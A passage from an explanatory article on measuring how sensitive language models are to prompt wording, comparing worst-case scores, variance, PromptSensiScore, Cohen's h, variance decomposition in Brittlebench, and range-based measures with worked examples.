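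Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, used harsher paraphrases. They trained a model to rewrite factual questions, rewarding it when a rewrite kept the meaning but caused a small language model to answer wrongly. On the SimpleQuestions dataset, GPT-5 answered 54.9% of the original questions correctly. Of those, it got 9.9% wrong after one rewrite and 26.0% wrong in at least one of five rewrites. So it answered about 41% of all the questions correctly in the original wording and all five rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent 9.9% chance of causing a failure, GPT-5 would have failed at least once on about 41% of the questions it first got right, rather than 26.0%, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain questions. This test is closer to an adversarial attack than to ordinary use, although the rewriting model was trained against a different model and didn't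 adapt to GPT-5's replies.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026), GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 engineering problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6-Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time. The prompt was the same in all three runs, so wording didn't cause the variation. A worst-case score for GPT-6-Sol over three paraphrases might therefore be low even if paraphrasing had no effect on its performance.

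### How much weight the worst case deserves

The worst-case score is useful because it is a lower bound. A person's average score on the dataset can't fall below it, whichever of the tested wordings they choose, even if they choose differently for every question. Cao and colleagues argue that this matters because most users can't choose well. They have no answer key to test prompts against, and the failed attempts to predict bad wordings suggest that they wouldn't recognize a bad one.

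The all-correct share also has a direct interpretation when many people ask the same questions. Suppose customers ask a company's assistant 200 common questions, each in their own words. Mean accuracy estimates the share of replies that are correct, while the all-correct share estimates the share of the 200 questions that the assistant answers correctly for every customer. The second measure may matter more if a wrong answer leads to a complaint or a lawsuit.

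For an individual user, though, the worst-case score is far too pessimistic a forecast, because nobody uses the worst wording of every question. In the small table, a person who always uses the same prompt gets 0.5 or 0.75, and one who picks at random can expect 0.55. To get 0.25, a person would have to use prompt 2 for Q2 and avoid prompts 2 and 4 for Q3. Llama-2-70B-chat would score 9.38 only if every user happened to choose the worst of the eleven prompts on every request.

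The minimum is also very sensitive to rare failures. Consider a model with a mean accuracy of 0.95 over ten wordings. If it fails the same 5% of questions every time, its worst-case score is 0.95. If its failures never fall on the same question twice, each one spoils a different row, and the worst-case score is 0.50. In general, with $K$ wordings,

$$1 - K(1 - \text{mean}) \le \text{worst case} \le \text{mean}$$

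A model can have a worst-case score of 0.50 even if it answers correctly on nine in ten wordings of every question it sometimes fails. A single paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning, or a single grading error, also makes the whole question count as failed. Taking a low quantile of each question's scores across wordings, instead of the minimum, would make the result less sensitive to isolated failures.

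Perhaps the most serious objection is that the bound covers only the wordings that someone thought to test. Cao and colleagues calculated what Llama-2-70B-chat's worst-case score would have been with fewer prompts per request, averaging over every possible selection:

| Prompts per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 29.18 | 21.01 | 17.48 | 13.95 | 11.19 | 9.93 | 9.38 |

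The curve flattens only slowly as prompts are added. Ten paraphrases were considered sufficient because of this flattening, but the eleventh prompt still lowered the score by 0.55 points, about 6% of its remaining value. A twelfth would probably have lowered it again.

Adding more paraphrases of the same kind is a fairly gentle test of this, since new kinds of wording can lower scores more. Zhan and colleagues asked models to answer in an exact number of words, and phrased the requirement in six ways. Pooled over eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the weakest phrasing had a success rate of 28.9%, compared with 49.5% for the plain instruction. When they tried four more phrasings, one of them, "Use no word count except N", lowered the minimum to 18.7%. No single phrasing was the weakest for every model, so a benchmark can't solve the problem by adding one wording known to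 be difficult. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues advise against ranking models by worst-form scores and recommend reporting those scores for a declared set of wordings.

The best-case score has the opposite problem, as it can only rise with more wordings. Faghih and colleagues interpret it as latent knowledge, since a model that names the right city under one of eight phrasings presumably has the fact stored. A lucky guess among thousands of cities is unlikely. This interpretation is reasonable for open questions but fails for multiple choice, where a model that guessed afresh among four options for each wording would get at least one of ten wordings right 94% of the time. Picking the best phrasing also requires the answer key. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a study of small models for routine tasks, rejects choosing the best phrasing after the fact because that would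 measure the search for prompts and not the model.

Raising a model's worst-case score may lower its average score. Cao and colleagues had the Llama models give one reply to all eleven wordings of a request by averaging the probabilities of each next word across the wordings. Every wording then gets the same reply, so the worst-case, average and best-case scores are identical. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 31.36 with this method, up from a worst case of 9.38 and an average of 29.18. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the worst case rose from 4.83 to 17.26, but the average fell from 23.97 to 17.26.

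## Variance-based scores: how much of the variation comes from the prompt

The range and the worst-case score depend only on the extremes of a row, so neither can distinguish Q2 from Q3 in the small table. The variance can, because it depends on every score in the row. The variance of the whole table also splits exactly into one part for differences between questions and another for differences between prompts on the same question.

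### The variance of one example

As a formula, the *per-example variance* is:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_i\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the mean score of example $i$ over its $K$ prompts. Q2 has four 1s and one 0, so its mean is 0.8. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.80, and the variance is 0.80/5 = 0.16.

If each answer scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, the variance across prompts can be computed from $p$ alone, the share of prompts under which the model answers correctly. The mean score is $p$, so the correct answers score $1-p$ above the mean and the wrong ones score $p$ below it. The variance is therefore $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$.

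| | Share correct, $p$ | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Q3 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds under half of the prompts. Like the range, it is zero when the model succeeds under all of them or none, so evaluators may want to leave out the questions that a model never solves.

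The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is on the same scale as the scores. Sadrieh cites tests by Cao and colleagues in which the largest Llama-2 chat model gave better answers on average than the smallest but was no steadier. Its standard deviation across prompts was 0.156, compared with 0.133 for the smallest. Averaging standard deviations gives a different result from averaging variances and then taking the square root. In the small table, the first method gives 0.22 and the second gives 0.32, and a paper's "standard deviation across prompts" could be either.

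Per-example variance can also reveal effects of a training method that mean accuracy doesn't. Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each instruction and found that different phrasings often pushed the same weight in opposite directions. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before updating the model nearly halved the per-example variance when all the weights were trained, with little loss of accuracy. The other methods in the comparison, including the most accurate one, raised accuracy but didn't reliably lower the variance.

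### Comparing prompts in pairs

An average variance of 0.10 is hard to picture. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, use a measure that is easier to interpret, which they call PromptSensiScore. For each example, it takes every possible pair of prompts and averages the absolute difference between their scores:

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{j<l}\left|s_{ij}-s_{il}\right|}{K(K-1)/2}$$

The PromptSensiScore is the average of $S_i$ over all examples. When answers are scored as right or wrong, it estimates how often one person would get a right answer and another a wrong one if they asked the same question in different words.

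Five prompts make ten pairs. For Q2, the one failing prompt disagrees with each of the other four, so $S$ is 4/10 = 0.4. For Q3, two successes and three failures make six disagreeing pairs, so $S$ is 0.6. Q1 and Q4 have no disagreeing pairs. The PromptSensiScore of the small table is therefore (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.25.

This turns out to be the variance in another form. If $c$ of $K$ answers are right, then $c(K-c)$ pairs disagree, and

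$$S_i = \frac{2c(K-c)}{K(K-1)}$$

The squared distances in that row add up to $c(K-c)/K$. Dividing this sum by $K-1$ instead of $K$ gives the *sample variance*, a common version of the variance that corrects for the small number of prompts. It equals half of $S_i$. For Q2, the sample variance is 0.80/4 = 0.2 and $S$ is 0.4.

Zhuo and colleagues describe their PromptSensiScore as more accurate than a statistical analysis of how performance shifts. It improves on comparing whole-dataset accuracies, which was the usual practice, but on right-or-wrong tasks it ranks models the same way as the average per-example variance, provided they all answer the same number of prompts. The rankings can differ only for graded answers, because the variance squares each difference. Suppose ten examples each have two prompts. If one example's score changes by 1 and the others don't change, the PromptSensiScore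 is 0.1. If all ten scores change by 0.1, the PromptSensiScore is still 0.1, but the average variance is ten times smaller than in the first case.

Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models on common-sense questions, science questions, competition mathematics and programming. They wrote twelve prompts for each dataset by hand, three in each of four styles: plain, with a role for the model to play, with emotional encouragement, and with requirements for the output. Llama 3 70B was the steadiest across the four datasets. Larger models weren't always steadier, since the Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters had similar sensitivity scores. Steadiness also varied by task. Qwen1.5 14B was robust on common-sense questions but the most sensitive of the eight on mathematics.

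As a rule of thumb, they count a PromptSensiScore below 0.1 as high robustness. A very accurate model meets this standard automatically. For a given mean accuracy $a$, the average of $p(1-p)$ is greatest when every example has $p = a$, so the average variance can't exceed $a(1-a)$. With twelve prompts, the PromptSensiScore is 24/11 times the average variance, so a model with 96% accuracy can't score above 0.084, however its failures are distributed. This probably explains part of the near-linear relationship between higher accuracy and lower sensitivity that Zhuo and colleagues found on the easier datasets.

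Accuracy doesn't fully explain sensitivity. Putting solved examples before the science questions barely changed accuracy but clearly lowered sensitivity, and most of the drop came from the first example. A drop in sensitivity with little change in accuracy is better evidence of robustness than a low sensitivity score from a model that is nearly always right.

### Measuring from an original wording

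The variance and the PromptSensiScore treat all prompts alike. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the score on an original question with the average score over its rewordings.

This variance-based score was meant to replace the *performance drop rate*, which divides the loss in score by the original score. The drop rate works for adversarial attacks, which normally lower scores. Ordinary rewording can also raise them, and the drop rate gives equal-sized gains and losses very different values. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700%. If the original score is zero and the rewordings do better, the drop rate is undefined, and evaluators have to leave the example out.

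The replacement is Cohen's $h$, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. If $o$ is the original score and $r$ is the mean score of the rewordings, the version scaled to lie between −1 and 1 is

$$\tilde{H} = \frac{2\arcsin\sqrt{r} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{o}}{\pi}$$

A rise and a fall between the same two scores now have equal size and opposite sign. The arcsine stretches differences near 0 and 1, where a given gap is easier to detect statistically. For example, a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 has a size of 0.295, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 has a size of 0.141. On this scale, the conventional thresholds are 0.064 for a "small" effect, 0.159 for a "medium" one and 0.255 for a "large" one.

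With prompt 1 of the small table as the original, Q2 falls from 1 to an average of 0.75, so its $\tilde{H}$ is −0.33. Q3 rises from 0 to 0.5, so its $\tilde{H}$ is 0.50. The other two questions don't change. $\tilde{H}$ averages 0.04 over the four questions because the rise and the fall largely cancel. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.21, a medium effect.

The same contrast appeared in the results for seven models on factual questions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the detection of abusive statements. On the factual questions, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B fell from 0.37 to 0.33 after rewording. The signed effect was −0.04, below the threshold for "small", but the absolute effect was 0.15, almost "medium", because scores on many individual questions had risen or fallen. The steadiest model on those questions, Flan-T5-XXL, had an absolute effect of 0.06 but answered only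 13% of them correctly, so a model can also do well on this measure by failing consistently.

Fixed labels are convenient, but unlike the variance, they depend on which prompt is treated as the original. If prompt 2 is the original instead of prompt 1, the absolute effect in the small table doubles from 0.21 to 0.42 and its label changes from "medium" to "very large", while the average variance stays at 0.10. The arcsine also gives rare failures a lot of weight. A model that answers the original correctly and fails one rewording in ten has a medium effect on that question. With graded scores, the effect can be zero even when scores vary, for example when the original scores 0.5 and its rewordings score 0.2 and 0.8.

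Ackerman and colleagues' measure is good for a benchmark with an official wording, where the practical issue is how well results under that wording carry over to other wordings. Variance is the more natural choice when no wording has a special status, as with the 35 table layouts in ToRR.

### Splitting the total variance

None of these measures shows how much the prompt matters compared with the question. Romanou and colleagues measure this in their benchmark, Brittlebench, by splitting the variance of the whole table.

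Let $m$ be the mean of all the cells. The distance of any cell from $m$ is the distance from the cell to its row mean plus the distance from the row mean to $m$:

$$s_{ij}-m = (s_{ij}-\bar{s}_i) + (\bar{s}_i-m)$$

Squaring this gives the two squares and a cross term, $2(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_i)(\bar{s}_i-m)$. Within a row, the second factor of the cross term is constant, and the first adds up to zero because distances from a mean always cancel. The cross terms therefore disappear when all the cells are averaged, leaving

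$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}(s_{ij}-m)^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\bar{s}_i-m)^2}_{\text{between examples}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}v_i}_{\text{within examples}}$$

In the small table, 55% of the cells hold a 1, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The row means of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 have a variance of 0.1475. The remaining 0.10 is the average per-example variance calculated earlier. The prompt's share is 0.10/0.2475, or about 40%.

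Romanou and colleagues interpret the between-example part as difficulty, since some questions are harder for the model under any wording, and the within-example part as brittleness. A model's *brittleness score* is the within-example variance summed over all benchmarks, divided by the total variance summed in the same way. A benchmark's brittleness score comes from the same calculation with the sums taken over models. (They ran each prompt only once, so they treat the prompt's share as an upper limit that may include some noise from the model itself.)

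### What Brittlebench found

Brittlebench uses 15 kinds of prompt change: six to words or spacing, three of padding, three additions and three paraphrases. Including the unchanged prompt, each question has 16 configurations. The six multiple-choice benchmarks are MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA.

Changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the total variance in most of the six open-weight models, both small and large. For the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the total variance was lower and the prompt's share was a little over a quarter.

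The most harmful single change differed from model to model. These are average accuracies over the six benchmarks, in percent, without solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Unchanged prompt | Most harmful change | Accuracy after it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | random runs of spaces | 72.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | typos | 64.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | typos | 74.0 | 7.5 |
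| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | quotation marks as padding | 62.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | typos | 66.4 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | typos | 58.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | quotation marks as padding | 54.2 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | quotation marks as padding | 21.9 | 21.6 |

The typos were severe, since each word had a 50% chance of being selected for one. The padding was only five quotation marks before the prompt and five after it, which a human reader would ignore. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the table probably understates its usual accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three of the word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

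Solved examples made models steadier in ProSA but had mixed effects in Brittlebench. They reduced the damage from quotation marks for Llama 3.3 70B but increased it for Qwen3 8B, from 16.5 to 27.3 points. ProSA varied the style of its instructions, while Brittlebench corrupted the text, so a remedy for one kind of variation may not work for the other.

The losses were largest in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, word-level changes cut the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model may have understood the problems, but it copied split words from the prompt into its code, turning `number` into `numbe r`, so the code didn't run.

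Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap, even between two nearly tied models, so the rank correlations are more informative. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0.94 when two adjacent models out of six swap places. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, not much worse than one such swap. Line breaks and quotation marks as padding gave 0.63 and 0.67, roughly the value when the best model drops to fourth place.

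### Why the share can rise while sensitivity stays the same

The prompt's share of the variance can change even when the model's sensitivity to the prompt doesn't, because the share also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose an evaluator replaces Q4, which the model always fails, with an easier question that it always gets right. The row means are now 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 1, and the variance between examples falls from 0.1475 to 0.06. The average per-example variance is still 0.10, since Q2 and Q3 haven't changed, so the prompt's share rises from 40% to 62.5%.

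The effect is systematic for right-or-wrong scores, because the total variance is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the mean accuracy. If two models both have an average per-example variance of 0.04, the prompt's share is 16% for a model with 50% accuracy and 44% for one with 90% accuracy. A model can therefore get a worse brittleness score by learning to answer more questions reliably.

More than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA came from changes to the prompt, while differences in difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models are now about equally competent on MMLU and GPQA and differ mainly in robustness. The calculation can't show this because it adds up variances within each model's own table without comparing models, so eight identical models would have the same share of variance from prompt changes as one of them alone.

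Guessing is another possible explanation, particularly for GPQA, which consists of very hard science questions. A model that guessed afresh among four options under each of the 16 configurations would show almost no stable differences between questions, so the prompt's share would be about 94%. A high share can therefore mean that a benchmark is too easy or too hard. Reporting the average per-example variance and the mean accuracy next to the share would help tell these cases apart.

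### A prompt share of 2.7% on MMLU

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) also split the variance on MMLU and attributed only 2.7% of it to the prompt. The two results are compatible because they concern different questions.

Part of the gap comes from the prompts. Messing used four reasonable wordings with no typos or padding, and their accuracies ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. The rest arises because the percentages are shares of different totals. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, while Messing splits the variance of the benchmark's mean score, meaning how much that mean would change if someone repeated the evaluation with other questions and prompts.

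The small table shows how much this matters. Its within-example variance of 0.10 has two parts of its own. The five column accuracies have a variance of 0.01, which reflects prompts that are better or worse overall. The other 0.09 comes from prompts that help on some questions and hurt on others. In a mean over 4 questions and 5 prompts, differences between questions average out over the 4 questions, differences between prompts over the 5 prompts, and the combined effects over all 20 cells. Using the three parts as rough estimates gives

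$$\frac{0.1475}{4} + \frac{0.01}{5} + \frac{0.09}{20} \approx 0.037 + 0.002 + 0.0045 = 0.0434$$

The terms that involve the prompt now make up 15% of the total, compared with 40% for single answers. With 400 similar questions and the same five prompts, they would make up 85%, because adding questions reduces the uncertainty from questions but not the uncertainty from some prompts being better or worse overall. Messing warns that an error margin based on one prompt keeps shrinking as the benchmark grows, while the error from having chosen that prompt stays the same.

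One prompt can dominate the result. Messing wrote a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off before the answer. Including this wording and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variation on MMLU from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded it because it didn't keep the answer format fixed.

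## Range against variance: number of prompts, outliers and conflicting verdicts

The range and the variance often rank models the same way. Their rankings can differ greatly when studies use different numbers of prompts, or when one model fails rarely on many questions and another fails often on a few.

### How the range grows with the number of prompts

Suppose a question has a very large pool of equivalent prompts, and the model answers it correctly under a share $p$ of them. An evaluator draws $k$ prompts at random and scores each answer as right or wrong. The range is 0 if all $k$ answers are right, which has probability $p^k$, or if all are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. Otherwise it is 1. The expected range is therefore

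$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

For four values of $p$, this gives:

| Share correct, $p$ | True variance | Range, $k$ = 2 | $k$ = 5 | $k$ = 10 | $k$ = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.095 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The range depends on the number of prompts as well as on the model, so ranges from studies with different numbers of prompts can't be compared. A model that fails 5% of the wordings of every question would have a range-based robustness score $R$ of about 0.17 if it were tested with 35 prompts. A less steady model that fails 20% of the wordings would have an $R$ of 0.68 if it were tested with only two. A reader who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the second model is more robust.

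As the number of prompts grows, the range goes to 1 for every question on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. $R$ then approaches the share of questions whose result never changes, and no longer depends on how often the other results change.

For right-or-wrong scores and only two prompts, the expected range is $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$, exactly twice the variance, so the two are equivalent measures. They diverge as the evaluator adds prompts. The expected PromptSensiScore, which *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still uses with the twelve prompts from ProSA, is also $2p(1-p)$.

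### The smaller bias in the variance

The variance has a bias of its own unless the evaluator divides by $k-1$. The squared distances in a row with $c$ right answers add up to $c(k-c)/k$, where $c(k-c)$ is the number of disagreeing pairs of prompts. Each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs disagrees with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the sum of squares is $(k-1)p(1-p)$ on average. Dividing it by $k-1$ gives the true variance, while dividing it by $k$ gives

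$$\frac{k-1}{k}\,p(1-p)$$

For $p$ = 0.95, the variance calculated with divisor $k$ averages 0.024 with two prompts, 0.043 with ten and 0.046 with 35, compared with a true value of 0.0475. It roughly doubles between two prompts and 35, while the range becomes almost nine times as large.

Sadrieh divides by $k$, and the number of templates differs between the datasets in the thesis. This would understate the variance by a third for a dataset with three templates and by a tenth for one with ten, which slightly distorts comparisons between datasets but not comparisons of models on the same datasets. Dividing by $k$ is correct when the tested prompts are the only ones that matter, for example if a company uses exactly four templates and wants to know how much their scores differ.

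Even the corrected variance is unreliable for any single question when $k$ is small. With two prompts, it can only be 0 or 0.5. It is useful when averaged over many questions, because the errors cancel.

### Graded scores and the claim that ten paraphrases are enough

If an example's graded scores follow a normal distribution across prompts, the expected range is about 1.13 standard deviations with two prompts, 2.33 with five and 3.08 with ten. The expected range keeps growing as prompts are added, though each new prompt adds less than the one before.

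RobustAlpacaEval is a good test of this, because Cao and colleagues calculated the average range for every possible smaller selection of their eleven prompts. For Llama-2-70B-chat, in points of win rate:

| Prompts per request | 2 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average range | 16.33 | 33.60 | 44.18 | 45.48 |
| Expected range of normal draws, in standard deviations | 1.128 | 2.326 | 3.078 | 3.173 |
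| Average range divided by this number | 14.5 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.3 |

The last row hardly moves. The range grows almost exactly as it would if every new paraphrase were another random draw from a pool whose variability stays the same. (The average standard deviation that Cao and colleagues report for this model is 15.6, so the scores can't be quite normal.)

The levelling-off that led Cao and colleagues to consider ten paraphrases sufficient would therefore appear in the range of almost any pool of prompts. The formula predicts an increase of about 1.4 points from ten prompts to eleven, and the observed increase was 1.3. With twenty prompts, the average range would probably have been above 50.

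Ten paraphrases are enough to compare models that all answer the same prompts. The average range and the average standard deviation rank the seven models tested on RobustAlpacaEval identically, with Gemma 1.1 2B the steadiest and Gemma 1.1 7B the least steady. When Cao and colleagues looked for the requests on which each model was especially sensitive, the two measures also gave very similar results.

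Ten paraphrases are too few to reliably find rare failures. If a model fails on 5% of the wordings of a question, eleven random prompts (the original plus ten paraphrases) will miss the problem 57% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it requires 59 prompts.

### Two models that change places

The number of prompts is not the only reason the measures can disagree. Here are two models with the same mean accuracy, tested on the same ten questions with the same ten prompts:

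- Model X gets five questions right under nine prompts each, and the other five right under one prompt each.
- Model Y gets three questions right under every prompt, three wrong under every prompt, and four right under exactly half of the prompts.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average range | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average variance | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case score | 0 | 0.3 |
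| Best-case score | 1 | 0.7 |

Y is far steadier by range, but X is slightly steadier by variance. Every question in X's table has one answer that differs from the rest, which is enough for a range of 1 but adds little to the variance. Y varies on only four questions, but its variance on those is as large as possible.

A company deploying a customer-facing assistant should use the range, because Y can safely answer three of the questions however customers phrase them, while X can't safely answer any.

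Someone who asks each question in three different wordings and accepts the majority answer should use the variance. On five questions, X is wrong under only one prompt, so at least two of any three wordings produce the right answer. On the other five, the right answer can never get a majority. The choice of wordings therefore wouldn't change the user's results with X. With Y, the majority answer on four of the ten questions would be equally likely to be right or wrong, depending on the wordings chosen.

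The models differ little for a person who asks a question once, in their own words. Two people who use different prompts for the same question get different results 20% of the time with X and 22% of the time with Y. The variance reflects this small difference, while comparing the ranges of 1 and 0.4 would greatly exaggerate it.

The verdict by range also depends on $k$. If the evaluator had used only some of the ten prompts, the expected average ranges would have been:

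| Prompts drawn | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Model Y | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

By variance, X is steadier than Y. The range gives the same result with two or three prompts, but the opposite result with four or more. Two evaluators using the range could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models just because one of them wrote an extra prompt.

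### What a single unusual answer does to each measure

The range is easy to read because it is in the same units as the score, and it shows a failure at full size however rare the failure is. Suppose a bank's assistant quotes the wrong fee under one of 35 wordings. The range for that question is 1, while the variance is about 0.03 out of a maximum of 0.25. If 10,000 customers ask the question and their wordings resemble the tested ones, nearly 300 will get the wrong fee, though a variance of 0.03 makes the problem look negligible.

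Either of the two values behind a range could be a mistake. Suppose a model is perfectly consistent, but the grading script misjudges 1% of its answers at random. With 35 prompts, 30% of the questions will have at least one misjudged answer, and $R$ will be 0.70 instead of 1. With five prompts, $R$ would be 0.95. The average variance would be about 0.01 in either case. Adding prompts makes the range less trustworthy here, though it normally helps, because each prompt is another chance for an error to set the maximum or minimum.

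The same happens with graded scores when the metric is noisy. If ten replies are equally good but the metric's noise gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected range is 0.15. A row's highest and lowest scores therefore depend partly on the quality of the replies and partly on noise in the metric.

Picking the best prompt from a list has the same problem. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation conditions did, especially when the evaluation was small. It proposes choosing prompts by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated score minus a margin for uncertainty, so that a prompt isn't chosen because of a few lucky answers.

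With right-or-wrong scores, a single wrong cell can add only a little to the variance, but a prompt that fails on nearly every question can add a lot. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on five prompt variants. A fault in their own grading cut accuracy on one variant of a science test to between 0.10 and 0.20, compared with averages of 0.71 to 0.90 on the other four. They left that variant out of their best-minus-worst spread. For Qwen2.5 7B, including it would have raised the spread from 0.05 to at least 0.79. The variance of the accuracies would have grown by a larger factor, from less than 0.001 to about 0.10, because squaring magnifies large distances.

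### Fixed counts, resampling, standard deviations and trimmed ranges

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the spread over a fixed set of variants that the paper defines. This makes the models in one study comparable, but it doesn't help a reader compare two studies that used different numbers of prompts.

Unequal numbers of prompts can also make comparisons within a single study misleading. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues report the range between the best and worst accuracy for each group of prompt changes. The word-level group has six changes, and the other groups have three each. Even if all the changes were equally harmful on average, the larger group's range would tend to be a third to a half larger. This can't explain a difference as large as GPT-5's, whose range was 9.3 points for word-level changes and 1.6 for padding,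 but it could easily explain a smaller one.

A better remedy is to resample to a common $k$. If a study tested $m$ prompts and the model got $c$ of them right on some question, the expected range over $k$ prompts drawn from the $m$ is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{c}{k} + \binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

For a single question, the range resampled to k prompts is Access@k minus Reliable@k. For the small table of four questions and five prompts, the average range resampled to two prompts is 0.25, the same as the table's PromptSensiScore.

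Resampling can estimate the range a study would have found with fewer prompts, such as ten instead of 35, but not with more. It also requires the results for individual examples, or something close to them.

ToRR provides something close. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sorted each example's 35 scores from lowest to highest and averaged them over the examples, rank by rank. The resulting curve for each model begins at the worst-case score and ends at the best-case score. It also contains enough information to convert the range to any smaller $k$. The highest of $k$ randomly drawn scores is the one with rank $r$ with probability

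$$\frac{\binom{r-1}{k-1}}{\binom{35}{k}}$$

and the lowest follows the same rule with the ranks reversed. Because these weights are the same for every example, a reader can apply them directly to the averaged curve.

The standard deviation makes rare failures easier to see than the variance does. A question that the model fails 5% of the time has a variance of 0.0475 but a standard deviation of 0.22. However, if the evaluator calculates a standard deviation for each example and then averages them, the result again depends on the number of prompts $k$, even with the divisor $k-1$. For this question, the average result would be 0.07 with two prompts and 0.14 with ten. Averaging the variances and then taking the square root avoids most of this dependence.

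*CreditAudit* (2026) runs each model with a set of ordinary system prompts, such as a request for brevity or for careful checking, and reports the mean and standard deviation of its whole-benchmark scores. It then grades each model by where its standard deviation falls among those of all the models tested. The grade is easy to read but relative, so adding other models to the comparison can change it.

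As a compromise between using two scores and using all of them, an evaluator might take the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a row instead of the gap between its highest and lowest scores. Unlike the range, this gap stabilizes as $k$ grows, and one misgraded answer among 35 can't determine it. With right-or-wrong scores, the gap is 1 if the model's failure rate on the question is roughly between 10% and 90%, and 0 otherwise.

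Trimming removes rare failures along with grading errors. Suppose the evaluator drops the highest and lowest scores from each row for models X and Y. X's average range falls from 1 to 0, because each row loses the one score that differed from the rest, while Y's stays at 0.4. X now looks perfectly steady, although it answers no question correctly under every prompt. A trimmed range is therefore useful when the evaluator suspects grading errors, but it is a bad choice when a single failure could do harm.

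### How PromptEval estimates accuracy over 100 prompts

Estimating quantiles takes many prompts, which are expensive to run. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates most of the scores in the table instead of measuring them. It works in four steps.

PromptEval first chooses which template-question pairs to evaluate. It picks a template from those with the fewest answers so far, then a question from those with the fewest, and repeats this until it reaches the evaluation limit. Choosing pairs at random would leave some templates with many answers and others with none.

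Next, it fits the statistical model, in which the quality $q_j$ of prompt $j$ and the difficulty $d_i$ of question $i$ determine the probability of a right answer:

$$P(s_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_j - d_i)}}$$

A prompt with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of producing a correct answer to a question with difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one with difficulty 2. In its basic form, this is the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for school tests, except that prompts take the place of pupils.

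In the third step, PromptEval estimates each template's accuracy. It adds the real scores for the questions the template was tested on to the predicted probabilities for the others, then divides by the total number of questions. Finally, it sorts the estimates and reads off the quantiles. With 100 templates, the 5th percentile is the fifth-lowest estimate.

The smallest budget in the experiments was 200 answers, which is two per template and 0.81% of the cells for an average MMLU subject. Averaging two answers would give every template an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the spread would be mostly noise. The basic model does much better because it accounts for the difficulty of the questions. The better versions also calculate a template's quality from its text, using either a numerical summary of its meaning or features such as the number of line breaks. Answers from one template can then help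 estimate the quality of others with similar wording.

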